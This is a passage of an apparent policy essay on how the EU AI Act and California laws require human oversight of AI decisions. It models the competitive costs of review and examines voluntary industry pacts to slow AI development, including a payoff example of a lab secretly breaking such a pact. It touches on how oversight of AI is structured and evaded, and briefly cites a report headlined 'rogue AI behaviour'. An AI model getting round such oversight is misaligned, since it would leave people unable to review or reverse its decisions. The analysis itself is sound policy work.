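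The EU rule generally allows AI to act without prior human approval. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. It requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Under Article 14, a bank could therefore let AI refuse a loan if its staff could intervene, though other laws may restrict this.

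California's rule is stricter about review. The reviewer has to check the decision against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer can't use the AI's output if the evidence doesn't support it. This should prevent a manager from approving a list of dismissals without reading it. But the law doesn't define when an employer "primarily relies" on AI, so some employers may claim they don't. Another new California law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

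The effect of such rules on competition depends on which firms they cover. In the earlier example, if an error cost 100, a task cost 28 with human review and 11 without it. If the law requires review from every firm that sells the service, they all have costs of 28 and none loses customers to rivals that skip review. Customers pay more but get fewer errors. If the law covers only half the firms, those firms have to charge 17 more than the others or accept lower profits. The rule therefore creates the disadvantage that proponents of heavy delegation predict for firms that delegate less.

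That disadvantage can be tiny when review is a small part of a firm's costs. Suppose a Californian company with 1,000 employees and an $80 million payroll dismisses 100 people a year, and a manager spends three hours checking each case at $60 an hour. Review then costs $18,000 a year, or about 0.02% of payroll, which is far too little to lose the company customers to a competitor in Texas. A rule requiring a person to approve every customer service reply would cost much more, and companies could avoid the rule by moving the work elsewhere.

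The EU's rule also applies to foreign companies that sell or use high-risk systems in the EU. An American and a German lender competing for German borrowers must both comply. But a German manufacturer that uses AI to assess its workers may compete abroad with an Asian firm that faces no such rule.

### Whether rivals can agree to hold back

If no law binds every competitor, they could agree among themselves to be careful. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Neither company promised to slow down by a particular amount.

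Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, joined an accord at the White House that made them responsible for the safety of their own AI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* quotes a description of the accord as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

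OpenAI resumed frontier training two days after the accord. By mid-November, it had announced a pilot programme that gives four outside organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. The programme is a real concession, since competitors would pay a great deal for such access, but it doesn't limit how much OpenAI delegates or how quickly it trains new models.

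An agreement to hold back is hard to keep if a company can break it unnoticed. Suppose two laboratories each earn 10 a month if both hold back and 4 if both race. If one secretly breaks the agreement, it earns 30 a month until the other finds out, and then both race. Over a year, a laboratory earns 120 by keeping the agreement. It earns 74 by breaking it if the other finds out after one month, but 126 if the other finds out after three, which is about as long as OpenAI took to notify Australia. Evaluators inside the company could make cheating unprofitable by finding it sooner, provided they can see all the company's work and tell others.

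Competition can lead a company to drop even a public pledge. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A pledge with this condition can't restrain companies in a close race, when they are most tempted to cut back on control.

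Agreements between rivals have sometimes held for years. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their battleships, which were hard to hide. But the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so navies built more of them. Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but nobody can tell from outside how much authority the AI inside them has. The White House accord also leaves out Chinese laboratories, whose progress gives American companies a reason not to wait.

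Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to restrict output together. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected American engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. A law that applied to every developer would avoid the problem. American legislators are debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Such audits would make it harder to gain by neglecting security, but a company that passed them could still give its AI as much authority as it liked.
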